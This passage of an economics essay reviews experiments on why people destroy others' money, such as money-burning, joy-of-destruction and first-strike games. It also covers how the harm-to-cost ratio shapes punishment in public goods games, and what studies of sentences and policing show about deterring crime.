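3. Each player could anonymously destroy any amount of anybody's money. Depending on the session, this cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 cents for each dollar destroyed.
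4. The computer added up the destruction, and the players left one at a time with whatever remained, plus £3 for taking part.

The four prices correspond to harm-to-cost ratios of 50, 20, 10 and 4. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the highest price to stop nearly all the burning. But 62.5% of participants burned someone else's money, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings.

The share of people who burned did not vary with the price, and the amount they burned fell only at the highest price. It averaged about 940 units (£5.64) per person at prices of up to 10 cents and 525 units (£3.15) at 25 cents. In most of Zizzo and Oswald's estimates, a 1% rise in the price reduced burning by less than 1% (a price elasticity below one), so people spent more on burning when it was more expensive. At 25 cents, they gave up nearly 15% of their own earnings to burn.

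These results are hard to explain by spite alone. Someone motivated only by spite would need a spite weight of at least 0.25 to burn at the highest price, but only 0.02 at the lowest. If the share of burners is the same at both prices, then well over half of the participants had a weight of at least 0.25 and hardly any had one between 0.02 and 0.25. This seems unlikely, and people had at least two other reasons to burn in this game.

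One reason for the burning was unfairness. Players without gifts burned about one extra unit for every unit a favoured player had been given, but only about 0.65 for every unit won by betting. The other reason was that players expected to be burned themselves. One favoured player wrote afterwards that he knew the others would go after him, "So I fried them first (1000 each!)".

Expecting to be burned also makes burning cheaper. The computer raised negative balances to zero, so players who were going to end with nothing anyway lost nothing by paying to burn other players' money. About 27% of participants ended up below zero before this correction. A player who foresaw that risk would have faced an expected price of about 18 cents instead of 25. Zizzo and Oswald found no sign of this in the data, since burners were no more likely than non-burners to go bankrupt.

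Zizzo (2003) later ran a one-sided version, in which participants could burn without any risk of being burned. According to Jeon and Mago's (2026) review, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, people burned less in this version and responded more to the price, though they still burned to reduce inequality. So fear and anticipated revenge were probably part of the reason people responded so little to the price in the original game.

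### Harm that is free and harm that costs something

In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. They included only games in which a selfish player would not destroy anything. People chose to destroy in about 29% of decisions, and they destroyed about 20% of the maximum they could.

The rate varied widely between kinds of game. It was 22% in money-burning games and 33% in joy-of-destruction games, which are similar except that the players start out equal, so envy can't explain the harm. It was highest, at 60%, in the vendetta game, which Bolle, Tan and Zizzo introduced in 2014. Two players take turns, and each can, at a cost, steal some of the other's money or chance of winning a lottery. The game ends when neither has stolen for two periods in a row or neither can steal any more. Thefts after the first may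 be revenge, so the 60% is not a measure of unprovoked harm.

In the full sample, Karakostas and colleagues found no significant difference between games in which destruction was free and games in which it cost something. They did find one when they looked only at the 51 money-burning and joy-of-destruction studies, which had about 16,800 participants. There people destroyed less often when they had to pay, although the amount destroyed did not clearly change. The online appendix to *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* contains a version of this analysis from which the size of the effect can be compared with others:

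| Feature of the experiment | Change in how often people destroy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction costs something | −6 | −12 to −1 |
| Players got their money by a fair procedure | −9 | −15 to −3 |
| Other participants can see who destroyed | −20 | −37 to −2 |
| The players meet only once | +13 | 5 to 21 |
| The experiment took place in the field, not in a laboratory | +20 | 13 to 28 |

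These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are less reliable than a comparison within one experiment. Taken at face value, they suggest that charging people for destruction reduces it about as much as handing out the money fairly does. Destruction was more common when people met only once, as would be expected if the prospect of retaliation holds people back.

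Karakostas and colleagues coded each experiment only as free or costly, because pricing schemes differed too much between studies for anything more precise. The 6 points therefore come from comparing an infinite ratio of harm to cost with all finite ratios combined, and don't measure how destruction changes as the ratio rises. Prices of 2 cents and 25 cents per dollar of harm, which are ratios of 50 and 4, both count as "costly", so a difference between their effects would not show up. The researchers suggest that this coarse coding may explain why they found so little effect of cost.

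There is less evidence from within single experiments. For *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) first tried a game with 20 people who had to pay a fifth of the amount they burned and 20 who could burn for free. They used the free version in their main study because people's choices varied more in it. According to Jeon and Mago, Masclet and Rebière (2023) found that people responded to the price of destruction in much the same way whether the money was real or hypothetical. Together with Zizzo's two games, these results suggest that price matters, but less than the simple spite model implies.

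### Striking first

Fear has a much larger effect. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) designed a "first-strike" game in which two players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either player can pay to deactivate the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains no money but is safe for the rest of the game.

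Jeon and Mago report that nobody struck when only one of the two players could, but that the rate of destruction was 77.8% when both could. Most of the strikes came in the first round, and pairs who did not strike in that round were much less likely to attack each other later.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) found the same pattern in a simpler game with a single round. About half of the participants attacked when the other player could also attack, compared with 4% when the other player could not. In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic argues that people will pay to protect what they have left even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack. When the experimenters offered a defence against the other player's attack, most of the people who had previously attacked chose it instead.

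This is strong evidence that the ratio alone predicts little. A strike harms the victim and costs the attacker whether or not the victim is armed, yet the share of people who strike rises from almost none when the victim is unarmed to half or more when the victim is armed. The results fit a low fear threshold, like the fisherman's 4%. They also show that many people feared a strike that hardly anyone would have made unprovoked.

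Raising the cost of fighting may still reduce it when people are afraid. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs bargain twice, and one side became stronger between rounds. The declining side could accept the first offer or fight while it still had the advantage. Wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller and when the players could communicate. When the cost of fighting was high, wars almost disappeared after some of the rising side's opening offers.

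### Hiding the harm

The joy-of-destruction game tests whether people do more harm when nobody can tell who did it. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, gave two players money and let each decide, at the same time, how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying it was free, and the same people played repeatedly. In the open version, the victim found out what the other player had done. In the hidden version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so a player who lost some could not be sure the other player had destroyed it.

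People destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and in almost 40% in the hidden one. Abbink and Sadrieh's explanation was that people enjoy being nasty and act on it when they can hide it. But victims in the open version retaliated immediately, so players may have held back for fear of revenge.

In *The moral costs of nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play only once, which removed the chance of later revenge. Each player could pay 1 unit to destroy 5 of the other's, a ratio of 5. According to Jeon and Mago, 25.8% of players chose to destroy the other's units in the hidden version and 10% in the open one. The groups were small, and these percentages correspond to 16 of 62 people and 7 of 69.

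Abbink and Herrmann also asked the players what they expected the other player to do. Among those who destroyed money, 9 of 16 in the hidden version and 6 of 7 in the open version expected the other player to do the same to them. Both players chose at the same moment, so destroying the other's money could not protect their own. These players seem to have been retaliating in advance for an attack they expected.

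Later evidence on visibility is mixed. Karakostas and colleagues found less destruction when other participants could see it, but no clear effect when only the victim could. (Their dataset seems to swap the two versions of Abbink and Herrmann's game, marking the hidden one as visible to the victim, but this is one study of many and probably doesn't explain the result.) Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer (2019) with 480 people in rural Namibia, in which more anonymity did not always lead to more harm. About 30% destroyed when their choice was hidden from the other players but not from the experimenter, 16% when they had to tell the experimenter in person, and 19% when nobody could identify them.

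### Reciprocity and spite

Staněk and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the motives. They gave 300 Czech and Slovak students three tasks:

- In the standard game, two players each had 60 Czech crowns (about €2.30), and each could burn 30 of the other's for free. Participants also estimated the chance that their partner would burn.
- In the conditional task, they had a new partner and chose what to do if that partner had burned in the standard game and what to do if not.
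- In the passive task, they had 30 crowns and could burn 30 of the 60 belonging to somebody who had no way of affecting them.

The combination of answers indicates the motive. A spiteful person always burns the partner's money. A reciprocal person burns only in response to burning, so they leave the passive partner alone. Someone who dislikes inequality also does what the partner does, but burns the passive partner's money too, because that makes the two equal.

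| Type | Burns if the partner burned | Burns if the partner did not | Burns a richer, passive partner's money | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | no | no | no | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | yes | no | no | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | yes | no | yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | yes | yes | yes | 1.7% |

The remaining 2% gave inconsistent answers. Burning was free, so a selfish student had no reason to prefer either choice and could have chosen at random. If many students had done so, more answers would have been inconsistent.

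The 1.7% was five people. Burning cost nothing, so the harm-to-cost ratio was infinite and even the slightest spite should have been enough to make someone burn. On this evidence, very few people have any wish to hurt a peaceful stranger. If so, even a very high ratio would lead to little harm as long as everyone expected everyone else to be peaceful.

Only 8.6% of students burned in the standard game, because few expected their partner to. But 45% were reciprocal, meaning they followed their partner's choice, and among them each 10-point increase in the estimated chance of being burned raised the chance of burning by about 5 points. A group like this could be peaceful or destructive at the same ratio of harm to cost, depending on what its members believe about one another.

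Staněk and colleagues also ran hidden and open versions of the standard game and found no significant difference between them. Their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. It is unclear whether hiding the harm matters when people play only once, since one fairly small experiment found an effect and a larger one did not. Hiding is more likely to matter in repeated play, where it also protects people from retaliation.

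### Harm with nothing to fear

Other researchers have found more unprovoked harm than Staněk and colleagues did. Jeon and Mago cite two experiments in which one player could harm the other, who was passive. Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse (2012) found that 15.5% of people did so. Jeon and Mago's own online experiment with Chowdhury (2026), with more than 400 Americans, found that about 11% did so when they knew nothing about the other person's income or politics.

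| Experiment | Rate when both can harm | Rate when only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 77.8% | 0% |
| Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi | about 50% | 4% |
| Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago | not tested | 11% |
| Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse | not tested | 15.5% |

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Abbink and de Haan's one-sided condition had a sample of only 26, according to the appendix by Karakostas and colleagues. Even if 10% of people were willing to strike without provocation, a sample of that size would include none of them about one time in fifteen. Price may also explain some of the difference, since striking cost money in the two experiments with the lowest rates and was free in the online one. A reasonable guess is that between 2% and 15% of people will harm a harmless stranger when it costs them little or nothing.

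People also harm others without provocation more often when they share responsibility. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) studied destruction that costs the person who does it money. Jeon and Mago report that the study's samples included more than 10,000 people, among them students, adolescents and nationally representative groups of adults. The rate of destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the harm to one member. It fell considerably when others could observe the choice or when the group had to discuss its reasons. Bauer and colleagues attribute the increase to people feeling less responsible for a choice they share, which makes the harm easier to justify morally even though it costs them the same amount of money.

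### Small stakes and student participants

The amounts of money in these experiments are small. Students in the study by Staněk and colleagues could destroy a little over a euro, about what a student earned in 15 minutes of unskilled work. Many people who would destroy a stranger's euro for fun would not destroy the stranger's savings, so the rates can't be applied directly to serious harm. Zizzo and Oswald point out that behaviour in bargaining experiments changes little when the stakes are larger, but refusing an unfair offer differs from destroying the money of somebody who has done nothing.

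Some of the destruction may also come from boredom, since a participant offered only a single button may press it just to have something to do. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022) found that giving people another activity alongside the game considerably reduced destruction, according to Jeon and Mago. Destruction almost disappeared when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property. Staněk and colleagues had their students play a different game first, partly to avoid such problems, and this may have contributed to the low rate of destruction they found.

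The possibility that participants misunderstood the game is a less serious worry. In about half of the Warwick sessions, Zizzo and Oswald gave extra spoken explanations and checked that each participant understood the consequences. Among those who appeared to understand the game, the share who burned money fell from 67% to 58%, but the average amount burned went up.

Students in laboratories don't seem to be unusually destructive. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratory ones, and no sign that journals favour studies with high rates of destruction. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran the joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23% from better areas nearby with a similar culture and politics.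 Fear of being harmed explains only part of the gap, because among herders who did not expect the other player to harm them, 22% in the poor areas and 7% in the better ones still destroyed money.

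## Experiments in which cheap harm serves as punishment

In most of those experiments, the victims had done nothing to deserve the harm. But when some members of a group exploit the rest, cheap punishment can make the exploitation unprofitable. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied this by letting participants pay to reduce one another's earnings after a game in which each can take advantage of the others. These experiments include the best direct test of the harm-to-cost ratio, in which people were better off when the ratio was high.

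### The public goods game

The usual public goods game follows the Fehr and Gächter design. Four players each start with 20 units, and each unit put into a common project pays every player 0.4. A unit returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Each player earns 32 (0.4 × 80) if everyone gives everything and keeps 20 if no one gives anything. Whatever the others do, a player gains 0.6 by keeping a unit instead of giving it.

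In the second stage, the players see what each of the others gave and can buy punishment points against them. A point costs the buyer 1 unit and takes *r* units from the target, where *r* is the punishment effectiveness. A player's earnings for the round are

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions − points bought − *r* × points received.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara give 20 each and Dan gives nothing. The project pays everyone 24, so the three contributors have 24 each and Dan has 44. With *r* = 3, each contributor then buys two points against Dan. They finish with 22 each and he finishes with 44 − 3 × 6 = 26. He would have had 32 if he had also given 20.

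Dan gained 12 by keeping his money, so the others must take at least 12 from him to cancel the gain. What this costs depends on the ratio:

| Punishment effectiveness | Points needed | Fee for each of the three contributors | Total loss, including Dan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

At a higher ratio, the same penalty costs the contributors less and wastes less money overall. But the ratio applies to everyone, so at a ratio of 4, Dan can also spend 3 units to make Ann lose 12, out of spite or in revenge.

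If all players are selfish, the ratio makes no difference. Punishing in the last round costs money and can't change anybody's behaviour, so nobody punishes and nobody contributes. The players can foresee this, so they have no reason to punish or contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

### Contributions rise with the ratio

Nikiforakis and Normann varied only the ratio of harm to cost. Their 120 participants played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Six groups could not punish, and six played at each whole-number ratio from 1 to 4. Players got new identification numbers every round and never learned who had punished them, so they could not take revenge.

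| Punishment effectiveness | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round | Gave everything in the last two rounds | Gave nothing in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 22.8 | 2% | 79% |
| 1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 35% | 23% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 52% | 2% |
| 4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 75% | 6% |

Contributions rose with each increase in the ratio of penalty to fee, but earnings didn't always rise, because fees and penalties both destroy money. At a ratio of 1, groups earned slightly less than groups that couldn't punish, and the improvement in earnings was statistically clear only at ratios of 3 and 4.

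Total harm rose with the effectiveness of punishment up to 3, then fell at 4. Over the ten rounds, the players took 300 units from one another at an effectiveness of 1, 512 at 2, 606 at 3 and 408 at 4. They bought 300 punishment points at an effectiveness of 1 and 102 at 4. Punishment was cheapest at 4, but there were few free riders left to punish.

Players did not seem to foresee any of this. First-round contributions were between 40% and 63% of the money available and did not differ significantly with the ratio. The groups' contributions diverged afterwards, as people experienced punishment or got away with giving little.

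Each condition had only six groups, and groups at the same ratio varied widely. At an effectiveness of 2, one group gave everything in the second half of the experiment and another gave less than a fifth. The small difference in contributions between effectiveness 3 and 4 could easily be chance, but the overall trend is hard to dismiss.

A ratio of 3 could come from a low fee or a heavy penalty, and these might affect people differently. In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied the two separately. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 or 3 units and took 1 or 3 units from the target, which gave one condition with a ratio of 3, one with a ratio of 1/3 and two with a ratio of 1. Cooperation held up only when a point cost 1 unit and removed 3. Egas and Riedl concluded that the ratio strongly affects how much people punish,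 and that its effect on cooperation depends on how much free riding goes unpunished.

### How much punishment people buy at each price

In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman measured the demand for punishment over a wider range of prices. Their 216 participants played five rounds in groups of three and never met the same person twice, so nobody could benefit later from having punished a free rider. Each player had $10 of play money per round and a private, randomly chosen price for taking $1 from somebody else.

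| Price of taking $1 | Harm-to-cost ratio | Average taken from each other member | Average spent on doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | infinite | over $3 | nothing |
| 5 cents | 20 | $1.95 | 10 cents |
| 10 cents | 10 | $1.62 | 16 cents |
| 60 cents | 1.7 | $0.49 | 29 cents |
| $1.20 | 0.8 | $0.38 | 46 cents |

People did less harm when it cost more, but the price rose faster than the harm fell, so they spent more on it. Zizzo and Oswald's money burners also spent more at higher prices, but here the price made a clear difference over the whole range. Even when punishment was free, players who gave less were punished more. A player who gave $4 less than the average of the others could then expect to lose $4.58 to each punisher, compared with $3.26 for one who gave $2 less.

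In Carpenter's *The demand for punishment* (2006), 72 students played 15 rounds in which the price of removing one unit of another player's earnings rose from 0.25 to 4 or fell from 4 to 0.25. After he allowed for how much the target had free-ridden, a 1% rise in price reduced punishment by about 0.8%. At that rate, halving the price would increase the harm for the same offence by roughly 70%. If cheaper punishment also leads to fewer offences, total harm rises less or even falls, as it did in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment when the harm per unit spent rose from 3 to 4.

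Individuals varied widely around the average. About a third of Carpenter's students never punished anyone. Free riders who punished other free riders were the most price-sensitive, cutting back by about 1% for each 1% rise in price. Contributors who punished free riders cut back by 0.3%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Anderson and Putterman also found that about 31% of their participants almost never punished, while 22% punished heavily regardless of how much the target had given.

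Punishment did not raise later contributions in Carpenter's groups. Each player could see and punish only one other member, so a free rider could be punished by only one person.

The ratio can also change without the experimenter intending it. Casari warns that in the Fehr and Gächter design, where the ratio depends on the target's earnings, it rises with group size. One study used this design to compare groups of five with groups of ten and found no significant difference in how people punished. But if everyone gives 10 of their 20 units and each unit in the project pays every member 0.3, a member of the smaller group earns 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 and a member of the larger one earns 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40. A punishment point takes a tenth of the target's earnings, so it would remove 2.5 units in the smaller group and 4 in the larger. The effects of group size and the ratio might therefore have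 cancelled out. Fehr and Gächter's main results held in a later experiment with a constant ratio.

### Punishing the people who contribute

Punishment supports cooperation only if free riders receive more of it than contributors do. In the four-player game, giving everything is better than giving nothing when

*r* × (points a free rider expects − points a contributor expects) > 12.

Suppose *r* = 3 and free riders expect six points. If contributors expect one point, the left-hand side is 3 × 5 = 15 and contributing pays. If they expect three, it is 3 × 3 = 9 and contributing doesn't pay, though it would at *r* = 5, where the left-hand side is again 15. If they expect six, the left-hand side is zero at any ratio, so contributing never pays and raising the ratio only destroys more money.

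In the experiments that made the game famous, most punishment goes to free riders. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (2017) repeated a laboratory version with an online sample and found that in both settings, most punishment was by high contributors against low ones. The online players punished in 7% of opportunities, compared with 17% in the laboratory, and earned more as a result. But in Anderson and Putterman's groups of three, 23% of all punishments went to the highest contributor or someone tied for that position.

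This "antisocial punishment" is much more common in some places than in others. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. A forum summary, *Anti-social Punishment*, lists seven cities where adding punishment did not raise contributions: Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Istanbul, Minsk, Muscat, Riyadh and Samara. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law, but a correlation across 16 groups doesn't establish the cause. The experiments do show that allowing people to punish each other can support cooperation in one society and fail to do so in another.

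Some people may simply like to punish. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same*, found that people's readiness to punish low contributors was unrelated to their altruism. Even punishment of free riders often comes from other free riders. According to the *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, a punished low contributor in a highly cooperative place would have been right about 90% of the time to guess that the punisher had given more, compared with 75% in less cooperative places.

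Antisocial punishment also changes what evolutionary models predict. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) simulates a population in which each player contributes, free-rides or stays out of the game for a small fixed payment. Strategies that earn more become more common. Without punishment, the population cycles as free riders replace contributors, players who stay out replace free riders, and contributors replace those who stay out. On average, 34% of the population contributes.

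If only contributors can punish, and they can punish only free riders, the circle stops at contribution and the average rises to 87%. When every type can punish every other type, the average falls back to 34%. Free riders can then punish those who stay out, and those who stay out can punish contributors, so each type can keep out the one that would have replaced it. Contribution rates above 65% occurred mainly where punishment did very little damage. Nikiforakis and Normann found the opposite, and the difference comes from who punishes. However, the model describes which habits survive over many generations, not how a group of students will behave over ten rounds.

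Rules about who can be punished can prevent some of this. Casari compares the design with a court, where a person can bring a case against anybody but the judge fines only those who broke the rules. The ratio of harm to cost is then high against offenders and zero against everyone else. In *Voting on Punishment Systems within a Heterogeneous Group*, players voted on who could be punished, and groups contributed and earned the most under a rule that allowed only low contributors to be punished.

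Paying punishers can undermine this kind of enforcement. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), 950 people took part in an experiment in which one player could keep $20 or split it equally with another. In some conditions, a third player could deduct $5 or $10 from the first, and some of these punishers received a bonus for doing so. Cooperation was less stable when punishment was profitable. A selfish punisher will take the bonus whether the first player shared the money or kept it.

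### When the target can hit back

Players in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment could not find out who had punished them. Outside a laboratory people usually can, so punishers, like attackers, risk revenge, which lowers their effective ratio of harm to cost. If a punisher spends 1 unit to take away 3, a one-in-three chance of losing 3 units in return raises the expected cost to 2 units and cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5.

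In an experiment published in 2008, Nikiforakis added a second punishment stage in which players could punish their punishers. According to Nikiforakis and Normann, the added stage reduced cooperation significantly and left the groups worse off than groups that could not punish.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a longer experiment, in which groups of four played 30 rounds and the ratio of harm to cost was 3. Ten groups played under each set of rules. In one version, punishers were anonymous and had one chance to punish per round. In another, players kept their identification numbers and could go on punishing each other within a round for as long as they had money.

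| | Average contribution | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Anonymous punishers | 13.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Identifiable punishers | 12.6 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Players contributed about as much when they could retaliate as when they could not, but when they could retaliate they kept spending money on punishment. The number of punishment points fell by 70% between the first and second halves when punishers were anonymous, but by only about 25% when they were identifiable. Much of the later punishment came from feuds in two of the ten groups. With so few groups, the difference in earnings between anonymous and identifiable punishment could be due to chance. It seems likely that most groups can cope with punishment by identifiable players, but that a few cannot and lose a great deal.

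Making people identifiable therefore has two opposite effects. In the repeated joy-of-destruction game, people did less unprovoked harm when victims could tell who was responsible. In the public goods game, being identifiable exposes people who enforce cooperation to revenge. An environment where everyone is identifiable will probably have fewer unprovoked attacks, but may also have fewer people willing to confront an offender.

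The field experiment in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) suggests that the risk of retaliation matters most for serious offences. People punished serious violations of a social norm no more than minor ones, whereas in laboratory experiments they punish serious violations more. They also worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious. If worse offenders seem more dangerous to confront, the expected cost of punishing rises with the offence, and the ratio of harm to cost is lowest for the offences the group most needs to punish.

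### How long the group stays together

Punishment destroys money immediately, while any benefit from better behaviour comes later. At a ratio of 3, one point destroys 4 units, including the fee. Each extra unit contributed gains the group 0.6 units, so the point must lead to almost 7 units of extra contributions to make up for the loss. If Dan responds by giving 2 more units in each later round, the group recovers the loss in four rounds. A group that breaks up after one round never recovers it, though Dan's next group may benefit.

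Groups in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment recovered their losses sooner when the ratio was higher. Their total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment in round four at an effectiveness of 4, in round seven at 3 and only in the last two rounds at 2. At 1, they had not caught up after ten rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis report that Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) let groups play for 50 rounds with anonymous punishers, and that punishment raised both contributions and earnings.

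Cheap punishment looks much worse when people don't stay in the same group. Anderson and Putterman changed the groups after every round. Players who could always reduce another player's earnings by a dollar for 30 cents or less contributed the most, $6.76 out of $10, but earned the least, $11.36. Players whose price was between 30 and 70 cents contributed $6.34 and earned $13.97. Egas and Riedl also found that earnings were lowest in the condition where punishment kept cooperation going, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation added.

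Groups can also earn less when punishment is too cheap. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) describes experiments with groups of ten in which punishing was free or cost 1 or 2 cents. In the first experiment, groups that paid 1 cent earned more than groups that punished for free. In the second, one set of groups paid 1 cent and did as well as those with free punishment, and another set paid 2 cents and did better than those with free punishment. When punishment was free, members punished defectors so severely that they lowered the whole group's earnings.

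## Evidence from crime and its prevention

Governments and manufacturers make crime riskier or more difficult when they hire police, lengthen sentences or fit better locks, and economists can study what happens to crime afterwards. Unlike laboratory experimenters, economists don't set the cost of doing harm or see every choice, but the harm they study is much more serious than the loss of a euro in an experiment.

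### Becker's model

The standard economic model of crime comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968. Offenders weigh their private gain, *g*, against their costs, as the selfish fisherman did. Becker doesn't assume that criminals have unusual motives, only that their benefits and costs differ from other people's. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, the condition is

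*g* > *c* + *p* × *f*,

where *c* is the effort and forgone earnings, *p* is the probability of punishment and *f* is its size in money. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom.

The victim's loss again has no direct effect on the offender's decision, but it can affect that decision through the penalty, because society takes harm into account when it chooses *p* and *f*. In Becker's model, society chooses them to minimise the sum of the net damage from crime, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. A patrol boat may be worth its cost to protect $1,000 nets but not $20 buoys. If the harbour authority set the expected fine equal to the victim's loss, every act would have a harm-to-cost ratio below 1, because the offender's cost would include the full harm plus his own effort.

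The amount of theft may also affect its ratio of harm to cost. Becker suggests that if theft is a competitive business, the thieves' time, equipment and risk of prison should add up to roughly the market value of what their victims lose. If stealing $100 costs only $60 in time and risk, more people will steal until the easy targets are gone and the next $100 costs about $100 to steal. The ratio for the last theft would then be close to 1 (or somewhat higher if the thief also breaks a window), whether theft is common or rare.

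### Rare harsh penalties and frequent mild ones

Suppose one harbour catches half of the people who slash nets and fines them $200, while another catches one in a hundred and fines them $10,000. The expected fine is $100 in both. If slashing a net takes time in which a fisherman could have earned $20, and he is indifferent to risk, he will do it in either harbour only if he gains more than $120.

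The harbour with the $10,000 fine needs far fewer patrols, so it gets the same deterrence for less money. Becker shows that if all offenders were indifferent to risk, society would do best to make punishment extremely rare and correspondingly severe. He thinks the savings on police and courts help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction.

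But offenders seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. In Becker's model this implies that they like risk, and would rather face a 1% chance of losing $10,000 than a 50% chance of losing $200. Another possible explanation is that offenders have little experience of rare punishments. In the harbour with frequent patrols, a man who slashes two nets a year has a 75% chance of being fined within the first year. In the other harbour he can expect to go about fifty years without a fine, and he may never meet anybody who has paid one.

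Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, suggests that arrest itself may hurt an offender more than the sentence does, through the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing. Suppose a man has a 5% chance of arrest, which would bring a $2,000 fine and social and economic harm equivalent to losing $5,000. His expected cost is 0.05 × $7,000 = $350. Doubling the fine raises that to $450, but doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $700.

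### Longer sentences

Measuring how punishment affects crime is hard because crime also affects punishment. A city with a lot of crime may hire more police and impose longer sentences, so simply comparing cities can make it look as if police cause crime. The best studies therefore look for changes in penalties or policing that were unrelated to the crime rate. A second difficulty is that long sentences reduce crime by keeping offenders in prison, even if they deter nobody.

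In Florida, offenders who have turned 18 go before adult courts, and the time they can expect to spend in detention after an arrest rises by roughly 230%. Little else about them changes that week. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, used records of felony arrests and found that offending fell by about 2% at that age. Their data rule out a fall of 11% or more. They fitted a version of Becker's model to these results and concluded that making sentences 10% longer would reduce offending by young people by at most 1.3%.

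Young offenders may not realise how much the penalty rises when they reach the age of majority. Nagin cites Hjalmarsson's analysis of a survey in which young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by only about 5 percentage points at that age. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that their behaviour changed.

Nagin describes two more studies of severe sentences:

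- In California, a third serious conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years or more. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had one and had stood trial for another, but whom the court convicted of a lesser offence. Arrests were about 20% lower among those with two. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.
- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with a previous felony conviction. Raphael and Ludwig compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities, and found no apparent deterrent effect.

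A much larger estimate comes from Italy, which released prisoners early on the condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each 10% increase in a former prisoner's remaining sentence led to 7.4% fewer convictions. But Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that prisoners with longer remaining sentences had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, and may have reoffended less because they had been harmed less by prison.

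### More police

The evidence that police deter crime is more consistent. In *The Effect of Police on Crime*, Chalfin and McCrary (2013) analysed medium and large American cities between 1960 and 2010. They estimated that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%, weighting each crime by its cost to society. They argue that earlier estimates were unreliable mainly because of errors in the counts of police officers, which they correct for.

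Sudden changes in policing give similar results. Nagin recounts that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, rose less. In Washington, authorities moved more police to the National Mall area whenever the terrorism alert level rose, and crime there fell.

In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some of the places with unusually high crime. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. According to Nagin, reviews of such experiments have found no substantial movement of crime to neighbouring streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

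Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible, which makes a crime look too risky to attempt, and less by catching people afterwards. The number of arrests per crime doesn't measure this effect, since a crime that nobody attempts leads to no arrest. Even very harsh punishments deter little if offenders think they are unlikely to be caught, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016).

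Researchers know much less about the speed of punishment, which is hard to measure. Even in theory its effect is unclear, because people would rather pay a fine later but may want to get a prison sentence over with. In one randomised trial that Nagin describes, the threat of a short, imminent jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Jail was also nearly certain if they didn't pay, so the trial can't separate the effect of speed from that of certainty.

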